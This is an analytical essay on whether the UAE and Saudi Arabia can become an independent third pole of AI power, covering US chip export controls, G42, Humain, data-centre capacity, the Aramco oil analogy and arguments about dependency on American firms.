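# Whether the Gulf becomes a third independent pole of AI power

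## What a third pole would be, and who the Gulf actors are

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group that leads the United Arab Emirates' effort to build data centres for artificial intelligence (AI). Its chairman is the Emirati president's brother, and its shareholders include one of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds. Since July 10, 2026, G42 has been able to buy the most advanced American AI chips without a US government licence. That permission lapses on April 6, 2027 unless G42 becomes an American company or wins a fresh approval, according to the US Commerce Department rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). Bloomberg has since reported that G42's executives held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42 declined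 to comment.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are both spending oil wealth on data centres, chips, AI models and stakes in AI companies. Some forecasters expect this spending to make the Gulf an independent AI power beside the United States and China. Others think the two countries will remain US partners or clients, or will gain influence by dealing with several sides at once. The forecasters disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the word "power" loosely.

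### What counts as a pole

A pole is a state or bloc that can develop and use advanced AI as it chooses and whose decisions the other powers must take into account. A country can be important in AI without being a pole.

A Gulf state can host data centres for foreign companies. In May 2025 the Emirati and American presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 was to build and several US companies were to help operate. Its computing resources are "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). (Hyperscalers are companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that run very large cloud data centres.) Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, also builds for foreign tenants. Its latest expansion with the chip company Nvidia totals 84 megawatts,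 including 50 for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

Humain's stated goal is to make Saudi Arabia the third-largest provider of AI infrastructure after the United States and China, according to Semafor's *Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN sharpens AI playbook* (2025). Reaching that goal would not by itself make the country a third pole, because the goal covers only buildings and power capacity, and foreign tenants could still decide what ran in the data centers.

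Gulf states also have a separate role as investors in foreign companies. MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI investment company, and the Kuwait Investment Authority belonged to a consortium that acquired Aligned Data Centers, a US operator with 5 gigawatts of capacity and a $40 billion valuation (Alexander, 2026, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*). The investors receive returns and perhaps some influence over management, but the data centers stay in the United States, under American law.

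A country can also use a great deal of AI. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. Reuters reported the remark in a story that The Straits Times carried as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). That would make the UAE one of the most thorough adopters anywhere, and if the models came from American companies, Emirati ministries would depend on those companies.

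### Chips, data centres and models

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations at once, as AI models require. Nvidia, a Californian company, has a near-monopoly on the best ones. A data centre is a building that houses thousands of these chips, linked together, and supplies them with electricity and cooling. "Compute" is the processing power the chips provide.

People in the industry measure compute in chips or megawatts, which convert roughly into each other. A gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) powers about 500,000 of Nvidia's recent chips, according to *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman 2026). At that rate of two kilowatts per chip, a shipment of 35,000 chips needs about 70 megawatts. Alexander puts the cost of a gigawatt at $10–20 billion or more.

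Training a model means feeding it vast amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its output improves. Training a frontier model, one about as capable as the best at the time, can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running a model means using the finished parameters to answer requests. A single answer takes little computing, but serving millions of people takes a lot, and replies arrive faster from a nearby data centre. Proximity is a large part of the sales pitch for Abu Dhabi because nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE.

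The same chips can often both train and run models, but the two jobs are quite different politically because a country that only runs models depends on whoever trained them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt, reduce this dependence but don't remove it, since the developer still decides whether to release the next version.

### How the United States controls chips made in Taiwan

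Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC makes the most advanced of them in Taiwan. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi can still need an American export licence, because US export law also covers certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. Factories that make advanced chips rely on all three. Companies that break the rules can face penalties and lose American supplies, which would be hard for TSMC or its customers to bear.

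American jurisdiction over a chip also continues after delivery. The regulations cover "reexports" from one foreign country to another and transfers between owners within a single country, so an Emirati company may still need American permission to transfer chips it has already bought.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, administers the system and has wide discretion. By July 2026 the licence requirement for the most advanced chips formally applied worldwide, but the bureau was enforcing it only for certain groups of countries, for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and other arms-embargoed countries, and for most buyers in the UAE. The bureau can also change policy quickly. In January 2026 its rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia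 chip, to case-by-case review. The UAE export rule, which worked in the UAE's favour, took effect on the day it first went on public display. The law exempts such rules from advance notice and public comment, so the bureau could reverse it just as quickly.

### The four tests

Four tests follow from the definition of a pole. A state or bloc needs enough capacity, the freedom to use it without foreign permission, domestically developed models near the frontier, and the ability to protect all this and act as one. Each is a matter of degree and the thresholds are debatable, but a serious failure on one is hard to make up for with strength on the others.

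Capacity comes first because a state without it has to rent compute or settle for smaller models. "Enough" capacity means enough to train a frontier model and serve the country's own government and economy at the same time.

Freedom matters even for chips that have already arrived. If a licence is refused, installed chips keep running, but the owner cannot replace them. Soliman points out that advanced AI chips have only a short period of peak performance before the next generation appears. A data centre with no new supply would therefore fall behind within a few years. The conditions attached to a licence can take effect sooner, because they can limit who may use the chips.

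A country with plenty of chips and full independence, but no leading models of its own, would need a foreign company to sell it access or a foreign developer to keep releasing open-weight models. Neither is guaranteed. China, the obvious alternative to American suppliers, has been weighing export controls on its models and chips, according to TNW. Building models at home also requires people who know how to do it, and their knowledge lets a country build the next model as well as the current one.

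The last test is partly military. Data centres are large, fixed and easy to find, and Iranian attacks damaged three in the Gulf in March 2026. A state that relies on a foreign army to guard its compute gives that army's government a say in its decisions. Acting as one matters most for a bloc, because outside powers can bargain with each member separately if the members compete for the same chips and patrons.

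Malaysia does well on some of these tests and badly on others. It is a single state at peace, and foreign companies have built large data centres in its southern state of Johor. In mid-2026 Washington was not enforcing a licence requirement on chips bound for Malaysian buyers. On November 19 a new rule imposed one on Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips might be diverted. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that the rule exempts qualifying customers with headquarters in the United States. A qualifying American company can therefore keep installing chips in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian company has to apply to Washington for one. Malaysia has succeeded as a host for foreign data centres, but it has no frontier model of its own.

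### Why there are two poles now

Alexander cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026, or around 15 gigawatts, leaving about 5 gigawatts for all other countries, including China. The Abu Dhabi campus would match that 5 gigawatts if it reached its full planned size, though other countries will keep building in the meantime. All these totals are rough. Brookfield, an investment firm, put the world's AI compute at 15 gigawatts in 2025, while the consultancy McKinsey counted 44 gigawatts of AI data centres.

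American companies also design the leading chips and train the leading models, and the American government writes the export rules. The United States still depends on Taiwanese factories for its best chips, but it stands apart because no foreign government reviews what American laboratories do with them.

China has far less compute, and American controls limit its access to the best chips. But it has its own chipmakers, its own models (DeepSeek's are the best known abroad) and armed forces that can defend them. In the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*, Soliman says China already has an "AI stack", meaning the full set of chips, infrastructure, models and software. He thinks it may be less powerful than the American one, but it is cheaper and will be good enough for many countries. Washington can slow a Chinese developer down by refusing a licence, but the developer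 doesn't need American permission to train a model on Chinese chips.

China's position therefore suggests that a third pole would have to be able to carry on after an American refusal, but would not have to match the United States.

### The Gulf actors

"The Gulf" is convenient but slightly misleading shorthand. The Gulf Cooperation Council has six members: Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain. Alexander finds no coordinated approach to AI among them, although their strategies are broadly similar. Calabrese's *AI and the U.S.-Gulf Tech Axis* ranks the UAE first by a wide margin, Saudi Arabia second, and Qatar some way behind. Within the UAE, most of the money and decisions come from one emirate, Abu Dhabi.

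AI companies and the state overlap heavily in the Gulf. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who formed G42 in 2018 and chairs it, is also the UAE's national security adviser and chairman of Abu Dhabi's council on AI and advanced technology. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, which began as a company wholly owned by the Public Investment Fund, according to Al Majalla's *HUMAIN*. The OECD's *HumAIn* (2026) reports that the fund has since allocated more than $40 billion to AI-related ventures, including Humain.

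| Actor | Country | Who stands behind it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | UAE | Sheikh Tahnoon (chairman); investors include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and Microsoft | AI group; leads the Abu Dhabi campus |
| Core42 | UAE | G42 | Cloud computing |
| Khazna | UAE | G42 and MGX | Largest data-centre operator in the country, with 29 sites in 2025 |
| MGX | UAE | G42 and Mubadala | Invests in AI at home and abroad; aims for a $100 billion portfolio |
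| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | Abu Dhabi government | Research institute; makes the Falcon models |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) | UAE | Abu Dhabi government | Graduate university for AI, dating from 2019; also trains models |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | Public Investment Fund; the oil company Aramco agreed in 2025 to take a minority stake | National AI company: data centres, cloud services and the Arabic model ALLaM |
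| Public Investment Fund | Saudi Arabia | Saudi state | Sovereign wealth fund; finances Humain |
| Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) | Saudi Arabia | Saudi state | Regulation and national strategy since 2019; developed ALLaM before Humain took it over |
| Qai | Qatar | Qatar Investment Authority | National AI infrastructure company |

### Timeline, 2023 to November 2026

- **May 2023:** The Technology Innovation Institute releases Falcon 40B, an open-weight language model.
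- **October 2023:** The United States extends its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, among other countries.
- **March 2024:** Abu Dhabi sets up MGX.
- **April 2024:** Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in G42 and takes a seat on its board.
- **September 2024:** President Mohamed bin Zayed makes the first White House visit by an Emirati head of state.
- **January 2025:** OpenAI and its partners, MGX among them, announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres in the United States.
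- **May 12, 2025:** Saudi Arabia launches Humain.
- **May 15, 2025:** The UAE and the United States unveil the Abu Dhabi campus.
- **October 2025:** Washington clears chip exports to American companies in the UAE but leaves out G42, as Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* relates.
- **November 19, 2025:** The Commerce Department authorises G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each.
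- **December 2025:** The United States launches Pax Silica, a grouping of countries on AI supply chains.
- **December 2025:** The Qatar Investment Authority launches Qai.
- **January 14, 2026:** The UAE joins Pax Silica, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.
- **February 28, 2026:** The United States and Israel go to war with Iran.
- **March 2026:** Iranian attacks damage two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain.
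- **March 26, 2026:** US officials tie the UAE's continued chip access to "demonstrable security compliance", as reported in Bloomberg's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).
- **April 2026:** Iran's armed forces warn that Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, is a potential target.
- **May 2026:** The UAE's ambassador in Washington confirms delivery of the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips.
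- **July 10, 2026:** The UAE export rule takes effect.
- **September 9, 2026:** Humain is turning to outside investors as the Saudi state reins in spending, reports Hancock (2026), in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*.
- **September 11, 2026:** Reuters reports that the UAE is revising its plans for the Abu Dhabi campus.
- **September 2026:** Bloomberg reports G42's talks about American majority ownership.
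- **October 22, 2026:** News emerges of Humain's 84-megawatt expansion with Nvidia.
- **November 9, 2026:** Humain has signed financing deals worth $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).
- **November 19, 2026:** The United States begins requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, and for chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies.

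## The case that the Gulf becomes an independent AI power

Most people who speak of Gulf independence in AI are describing a goal. Few outsiders forecast it, and the Saudi and Emirati officials who want it don't all mean the same thing by it.

### What Saudi and Emirati officials want

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, told CNBC on August 26, 2025 that only the United States and China should supply more AI than his company. *Saudi AI firm Humain is pouring billions into data* (Newsio, 2025), a repost of the CNBC story, also gives his targets of 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034. Amin repeated the third-place aim at an investment conference in Riyadh that October, Dawn reported. By September 2026, *The 'Switzerland' of AI* (Martin, 2026) was describing the plan as a bet that Saudi Arabia can join the United States and China as an AI superpower.

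Humain might rank third in AI computing power even if it misses its target share, because the United States and China will hold so much of the total. It wants to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, according to Fortune (2025). Its target of 6 gigawatts would be 6% only if the world had about 100 gigawatts that year. Pai, in *Accelerated investment in AI data centres in the GCC region*, expects the world to reach 100 gigawatts by 2030, up from less than 25 when he wrote. (Pai works for a consultancy that has advised on a Humain joint venture.) If he is right, Humain could reach 6 gigawatts by 2034 and still have less than 6% of the world total.

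Emirati officials talk more about sovereignty than about rank. Abdulla bin Touq Al Marri, the economy minister, said in 2025 that states must budget for AI as they do for defence, because "AI is a sovereignty for every single nation" (quoted in Zalayat 2026, *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil*). Faisal Al Hawi, who directs an AI unit in the Abu Dhabi government, called sovereign AI capability a strategic priority in a July 2026 interview with Alzaabi (2026, *Homegrown talent, sovereign AI and trust to power UAE's AI-native government*).

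MBZUAI, the AI university in Abu Dhabi, defined sovereignty more exactly when it released a model called K2 Think V2 in January 2026. It said sovereignty means "owning the full lifecycle of the model without hidden dependencies or external assumptions" (The Week, *Efficiency over scale*, 2026). The definition covers data, training and release but apparently not hardware, since MBZUAI (2026) announced the model jointly with G42 and Cerebras Systems, an American chip company.

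The UAE wants to build the infrastructure that AI runs on rather than compete directly with the United States in the most advanced models or chips, according to i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026). Its goal is therefore narrower than the word "sovereignty" suggests. Saudi Arabia's goal is size. Either country could achieve its goal and still need an American licence to import more chips.

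In September 2025 Microsoft suspended some of the cloud and AI services it provided to the Israeli military. Zalayat cites this decision to explain why Gulf governments don't want to rely entirely on foreign suppliers. Amin has made a more general argument, telling CNN (2025) that it is good for humanity if knowledge about AI is not "all centralized in one location".

### What outsiders forecast

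In a paper published on January 11, 2026 by INSS, an Israeli security research institute, Zalayat writes that the Gulf states hope to hold a large part of the world's AI production and use, as the major powers do, "while acquiring independent capabilities". But he expects that "in the foreseeable future" their AI industries will depend on hardware that comes almost exclusively from the United States and China. He still thinks the Gulf can build data centres faster and on a larger scale than the United States or Europe, and that Saudi Arabia may overtake the UAE within a few years.

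In December 2025 the Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* suggested that the Gulf could take 5–10% of new AI chip deployments over a decade, as a third centre aligned with American companies. Pai is more cautious and expects the Gulf's share of AI data-centre capacity to come to match its share of world output, about 2%. That would give all six Gulf countries together about 2 of the 100 gigawatts he forecasts worldwide in 2030, barely more than Humain's own target.

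Some rankings also sound like forecasts. TRG Datacenters, a Texas company, ranked the UAE second and Saudi Arabia third among the world's AI superpowers, ahead of China, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Megaprojects Push UAE and Saudi to Global Frontlines in AI Development*. China makes its own chips and trains its own leading models, so this ranking can't be measuring a country's ability to act alone.

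None of these forecasters gives a probability or a date for the Gulf becoming fully independent. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), a study of India and the UAE, comes closest to a general verdict. It concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they need not depend on the United States or China.

### The argument in four steps

Zalayat's paper contains most of the argument for independence, although he does not draw that conclusion. Amin and several American analysts supply the rest. The argument does not depend on a Gulf state designing its own chips.

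1. Surplus capital and power attract chips. The ruling families of Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar control about $3.5 trillion in sovereign wealth, by Zalayat's estimate, and their countries can generate more electricity than they use. American data centres already consumed 4.4% of the country's power in 2023, and CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, an essay from a Washington think tank, cites a projection that this share will triple by 2028. Amin told Oxford Business Group's *Tareq Amin, CEO, HUMAIN* that energy is the biggest constraint on AI infrastructure anywhere, and that Saudi Arabia can fill the gap and sell compute as an export. In September 2026 he told Martin that Humain was selling all its capacity before installing it.

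2. Hosting chips creates bargaining power over the firms and governments that need them. For decades the Gulf supplied oil and the United States supplied protection. When Iran attacked Saudi oil facilities in 2019 and Washington did not respond, Zalayat argues, Gulf rulers learned that their oil no longer guaranteed that protection. They hope data centres will. If American companies develop and run their main models in the Gulf, the United States could no more afford an interruption there than it could once afford an oil stoppage. The Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* describes the Gulf's money and speed as an "external accelerator" for American AI, which is something Washington would not want to lose.

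3. Bargaining power buys skills, models and better terms. The terms have already improved a good deal, at least for the named Emirati recipients that have been able to buy chips without a licence since July 2026. Skills are following too, on Amin's account. He told Martin that a partnership with Reflection AI, an American developer, is teaching his staff to improve ALLaM, Humain's Arabic model. If a foreign supplier cut off access, he would fall back on open-weight models, which he believes give Humain an answer to any geopolitical scenario.

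4. Customers in Asia and Africa come to depend on Gulf services. The UAE has committed $1 billion to AI infrastructure and services across Africa, and G42 is leading a similar deal in Vietnam, according to the CSIS essay. Hussain, in *UAE ditches oil for AI to build Global South tech 'bridge'*, describes a strategy of exporting language models to markets that the big developers serve badly. The Atlantic Council sees the UAE offering infrastructure to countries that don't want to take all their technology from one superpower. Such customers would bring in revenue that doesn't depend on Washington. They would also have their own reasons to protest if Washington cut off the Gulf's chips.

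Customers abroad justify more data centres, which attract more chips, and each round of expansion gives the host country more trained people and more bargaining power. On this view, American permission matters a great deal in 2026 but less every year after that, because refusing it would hurt a growing number of American companies.

### The comparison with oil

"Compute is the new oil," Soliman told the BBC. People in the Gulf have seen a foreign-run oil industry become a national one within a lifetime, so the comparison has a more specific meaning for them. In the Washington Examiner's *America holds the chips*, an Emirati writer recalls a grandfather who dived for pearls and a father who spent his career in oil, and presents compute as the next resource. He calls it the most ambitious bet his country has made and the one "most likely to fail".

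In 1933 Saudi Arabia granted an oil concession to Standard Oil of California. The company brought money, equipment and engineers, and the kingdom received payments for its oil. In 1950 the kingdom obtained half of the profits. It bought a quarter of Aramco, the company that held the concession, in 1973, raised its share to 60% the next year and owned all of it by 1980. Saudi Arabia stopped shipping oil to the United States from October 1973 to March 1974, but the takeover continued by negotiation. Abu Dhabi stopped at a 60% share of its main concessions, which it took in 1974, and left the rest to its foreign partners.

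That history is a good precedent in one respect, because Saudi Arabia bought control of Aramco gradually and without a lasting break with the United States. Today's dependence on American companies therefore need not be permanent. Zalayat thinks Riyadh wants Humain to do for AI what Aramco does for oil. Aramco controls Saudi oil from the well to the customer, which lets the kingdom influence supply and prices.

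The comparison fails because chips lose their value much faster than oil reserves. When Saudi Arabia completed its purchase of Aramco, the oil was still in the ground and would keep its value for decades. A government that took over a data centre would get a building, a power supply and a stock of chips that newer ones would soon outclass. Amin says Humain is building towards 3 gigawatts, which would take 1.5 million chips at Soliman's rate of 500,000 per gigawatt. If Humain replaced them every five years, it would need 300,000 new chips a year from abroad, more than eight times the 35,000 that Washington authorised for it in November 2025, and a foreign government could refuse each purchase.

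Aramco also relied on imported equipment after 1980, yet Saudi Arabia still controlled its oil. But companies in several countries could supply drilling rigs, and late delivery of a rig did not make the oil worth less. The Gulf depends on Nvidia for the best AI chips, and the comparison would be much stronger if the Gulf had a second supplier whose sales Washington could not block.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that electricity is the real equivalent of oil. Power plants, grid connections and land outlast several generations of chips, and if energy is the scarcest input, as Amin says, then the country that has it holds the durable part of the business. This is the best reply, but it is limited because countries cannot create oil deposits, whereas they can build power plants if they are willing to pay for them. The CSIS essay also argues that compute depends on chips, software, energy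 and data centres together, so no single place can control it or impose an embargo like those of the oil era.

Oil producers also had OPEC, the cartel through which they set output together. In AI, Saudi Arabia and the UAE are building competing, parallel infrastructure, which weakens both against their suppliers, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*. Hussain describes the UAE's OPEC era as over, so the two are no longer partners in oil either.

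### Which step matters most, and how to check each by 2030

The argument depends most on the third step. A country that only hosts chips, bargains over them and resells compute can still be a successful client. It becomes a pole only if it uses its bargaining power to secure a supply of chips that no foreign government can stop, and to develop its own models. This step also requires the most from Washington, which has good reasons to sell the Gulf more chips but would have to give up its control over the next shipment, the source of its influence.

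The second step is weaker than it looks, because the Gulf also depends on American companies. An American company that lost a data centre in Abu Dhabi would lose some of its capacity, while Abu Dhabi would lose all access to the next generation of chips if it lost its American suppliers. CSIS calls this relationship "asymmetric interdependence". Threatening to cut off American customers would also frighten away new ones, so the Gulf probably has the most bargaining power when it doesn't make that threat.

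Each step implies something that an observer could check by 2030.

| Step | What would support it by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Capital and power attract chips | The Gulf holds well over 2% of the world's AI compute, and customers pay enough to cover the real cost of power |
| Hosting creates bargaining power | Washington gives way in a dispute with a Gulf government because American companies need the data centres there |
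| Bargaining power buys skills, models and better terms | Chips arrive with no expiry date on the permission and no demand for American ownership; a team in the Gulf trains a model near the frontier |
| Customers depend on Gulf services | Ministries and large companies in Africa and Asia sign long contracts for models that a Gulf company controls |

The first of these is the most likely to come true, though it is less secure in Saudi Arabia than talk of surplus capital implies. Amin wants outside investors and lenders to provide 70% of Humain's financing, and Humain has begun preparing to list its shares, as Hancock reports. Cheap power may not last either. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, calculates that the Saudi state can absorb the gap between what data centres pay for energy and what it costs while they use 1% of national demand, but that the gap could strain the budget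 at 11%. AGSI also notes that the leading American laboratories have already committed most of their training compute through 2027, so the contracts they sign for 2028 and later will be a better measure of demand than Humain's current sales.

For the fourth step, the number of customers matters less than what they are buying. If a Kenyan ministry rents an American model that runs in Abu Dhabi, it depends mainly on the American developer, and the UAE earns a hosting fee. Only models under Gulf control would make the ministry dependent on the Gulf. Amin said in September 2026 that nobody in the Middle East could yet claim to have built a state-of-the-art frontier model.

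An early test of the third step comes on April 6, 2027, when G42's licence-free access to chips is due to lapse. If Washington renews it while G42 remains under Emirati control, Abu Dhabi will have won better terms. If G42 sells a majority stake to American companies, it will keep its chips but give up the kind of ownership that Gulf governments acquired in their oil industries in the 1970s.

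## The case that the Gulf remains part of the American system

Many analysts expect Saudi Arabia and the UAE to stay inside an AI system run by American companies and officials, but they disagree about whether this is good for the two countries. Some describe a partnership in which each side supplies what the other lacks. Others describe a dependency in which the Gulf provides land, power and money while Americans keep the technology and decide who gets it. Both camps agree on most of the facts and differ mainly over what would happen if the relationship broke down.

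### The partnership view

Mohammed Soliman made a detailed case for partnership in *From Crude to Compute*, a Middle East Institute report from December 2025. He foresees a third centre of compute that would be "commercially and technically aligned with American firms". Such a centre would enlarge one of the two existing poles, which is nearly the opposite of creating a third.

Soliman lists what a country needs to compete in AI: the newest chips, money, electricity, engineers who can link thousands of processors together, and cables to carry the data. A country that lacks any one of these cannot seriously compete. The Gulf lacks chips and engineers, and the United States is short of electricity, so Gulf data centres full of American chips would ease both shortages. They could also win customers in Africa and South Asia before Chinese suppliers do.

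He also thinks Washington has to hurry. In late 2025 China could not yet make and install enough advanced chips abroad to fill a gigawatt data centre. He thinks this gave the United States a few years "to lock the Gulf into its AI ecosystem". He recommends a formal compact between the United States and the Gulf states, with trusted status and faster licences for Gulf countries. Gulf access to chips was evidently not secure without such a compact. The General Catalyst Institute, which belongs to an American venture capital firm, supported the report.

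After Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in March 2026, some people in Washington concluded that companies should move their AI work out of the Gulf to safer places. The attacks did not change Soliman's mind, and in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions* (July 2026) he argued against such a move.

Other advocates of partnership call the UAE and Saudi Arabia swing states. Neither country can easily compete with the leaders in chip design or frontier models, but each has enough money and energy to matter to whichever side it joins. Their governments therefore try to make themselves indispensable as investors and as hosts for data centres. These advocates argue that Washington should welcome the effort and draw the two countries closer, because involvement gives it leverage over the new data centres, while neglect would leave room for China. Their argument is based on American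 interests, and it works for the Gulf only as long as Gulf interests are the same.

American officials make the case in both friendly and tougher terms. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, told allies in June 2026 that governments everywhere were asking how to build trustworthy AI and secure their supply chains. "No country can answer those questions alone," he said, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Before a congressional committee, he framed the matter as survival, saying the question was who would control the industrial foundations of AI and "who will be forced to depend on those who do", as New India Abroad reported. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that American AI diplomacy "boxes China out of the Middle East". Fast Company (2025) disputed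 that claim because Gulf economies already rely heavily on Chinese suppliers.

### What a Gulf ruler gets out of it

The first attraction is protection. Zalayat argues that Gulf rulers hope data centres will secure it now that oil no longer does. The United States has been cutting troop numbers and closing military sites in the Middle East, and an essay in War on the Rocks argues that American-backed data centres now do some of the "quiet work that bases once signaled". *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy*, a July 2026 commentary in Arab News, likewise argues that Washington no longer measures the Gulf's importance only by oil, shipping lanes and bases.

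No treaty backs the hope of protection, and the data centres also attract attacks. Iran said it had targeted cloud facilities for "their role in supporting military operations", according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, a June 2026 essay.

The second attraction is the technology. Gulf leaders want AI for their armed forces, intelligence services and oil industry, as well as for economic growth after oil, as the Middle East Institute explains in its primer. For most of these purposes, an excellent American model is more useful than a mediocre national one. Inside Telecom's *Complete AI Sovereignty Remains Out of Reach for Gulf Countries* describes a "moving gap": by the time a regional model catches up with today's technology, American companies have released the next generation. The article treats this gap as an obstacle to sovereignty, but it is also a good reason to remain a customer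 in good standing, since customers get each new generation without having to invent it.

Early access matters too, because money alone doesn't buy scarce chips. Silicon Canals points out that when Nvidia's best product is sold out, Gulf buyers compete with American ones that are at least as eager and well connected. Political favour can spare a buyer months of waiting for a licence once the chips are ready, though it can't increase the supply. A data centre that opens a year before its rivals can sign up customers who may not want to move later.

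American operators also offer protection against the loss of a data centre. Kevin Allison, who runs the policy intelligence company Minerva Technology Futures, told The National (2026) that the war had exposed a paradox in some digital sovereignty projects. He imagined an attack that starts a fire in a data centre and triggers a fire suppression system that disables the site. A government that insists on keeping everything at home may then have nowhere to move the work, whereas a company with data centres on several continents can move it elsewhere.

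Saudi Arabia seems to find these benefits persuasive even though it talks more about autonomy. The Washington Institute reported that most of the ventures Humain announced at the kingdom's LEAP technology conference were with American companies, and took this as proof of a clear preference for American partners. It advised Washington to offer deeper cooperation, but with conditions.

### The dependency view

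Critics think those conditions matter most. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* finds a foreign decision-maker at each layer of an AI system. The United States licenses the chips. Foreign companies run many of the clouds, and their home governments keep legal power over those companies. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US law enforcement compel American companies to hand over data they store anywhere in the world (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If an American company operates a data centre in Riyadh, an American court can still order that company to hand over the Saudi data stored there.

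The essay's most original point is that the questions people put to an AI system reveal sensitive information to its operator. A national oil company that uses a foreign-run model to plan its trading reveals its production forecasts and hedging strategy. A ministry that asks for help with emergency planning reveals which emergencies it expects. Storing old data at home doesn't prevent this, because the operator receives the queries as they arrive. No Gulf state has publicly named the problem as a risk to its sovereignty. The essay gives no example of an American agency exploiting such queries, so the danger remains hypothetical, though a government would have trouble finding out if it happened.

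Fast Company Middle East's *The GCC's AI sovereignty debate is moving from data residency* argues that authority over a system belongs to whoever holds the encryption keys, decides who can log in and controls software changes. An Emirati company could own the land, building and chips and still need an American engineer to install an update.

Several critics see this as the purpose of American policy. The Week's *Washington's realpolitik to anchor Saudi Arabia to the US with AI chips* (2025) says Washington expects "sovereign" Saudi AI to depend on American hardware and software, which would give Washington long-term leverage. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) accuses President Trump of seeking personal enrichment and the dominance of American companies in key markets. It adds that Gulf investors have been putting money into American technology companies for two decades, and their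 countries are now taking on part of the infrastructure as well.

"Sovereign" has become a sales term. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), which compares today's policies with earlier struggles over oil, notes that companies now market sovereign AI factories, clouds and language models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts more than 130 national projects for sovereign AI. Most are infrastructure projects, and Nvidia supplies the chips for about half of those, SiliconANGLE reports. Governments in dozens of countries therefore depend on the same American company for their sovereign AI projects.

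Not all regional critics expect the Gulf to become independent. ORF Middle East argues that only the United States and China come close to having a complete AI industry, which leaves other states to "manage dependencies". Emirati officials seem to agree up to a point, and their complaint is more about the UAE's place in the American system than about the system itself. According to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, they accept the security reasons for American export controls but object to how Washington applies them and how it classifies the UAE.

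Almost every country depends on foreigners for something in AI, and the United States itself depends on Taiwanese factories. The Gulf's reliance on Americans is therefore weak evidence that it remains part of the American system, unless we also know how much Americans rely on the Gulf.

### Who loses more, and how soon

Two countries are interdependent if a break between them would hurt both badly. If one would suffer much more, or much sooner, it is dependent on the other. Speed matters because the country that can hold out longer can wait for the other to give in. A rough comparison for the Gulf and the United States looks like this:

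| What stops | What the Gulf loses | What the United States loses |
|---|---|---|
| Access to American models | The service itself, at once | Some revenue |
| Shipments of new chips | Little at first; its data centres fall behind within a few years | Sales, though other buyers are waiting |
| American use of Gulf data centres | Its main customers, as soon as they leave | Capacity that could take years to rebuild elsewhere |
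| Gulf investment in American AI | Future returns | Money for new projects |
| Qatari gas and helium | Export income, at once | Chip supplies, once Asian factories use up their stocks |

The United States can withdraw models faster than any other AI technology it supplies. *The Sovereignty Paradox*, by the consultancy Axon Partners Group, reports that a US export-control order forced the American developer Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for users worldwide. It says a single weekend was enough to show that a foreign government can remove access. Because the order affected users everywhere, a Gulf ministry could lose its main model over a dispute that did not involve it.

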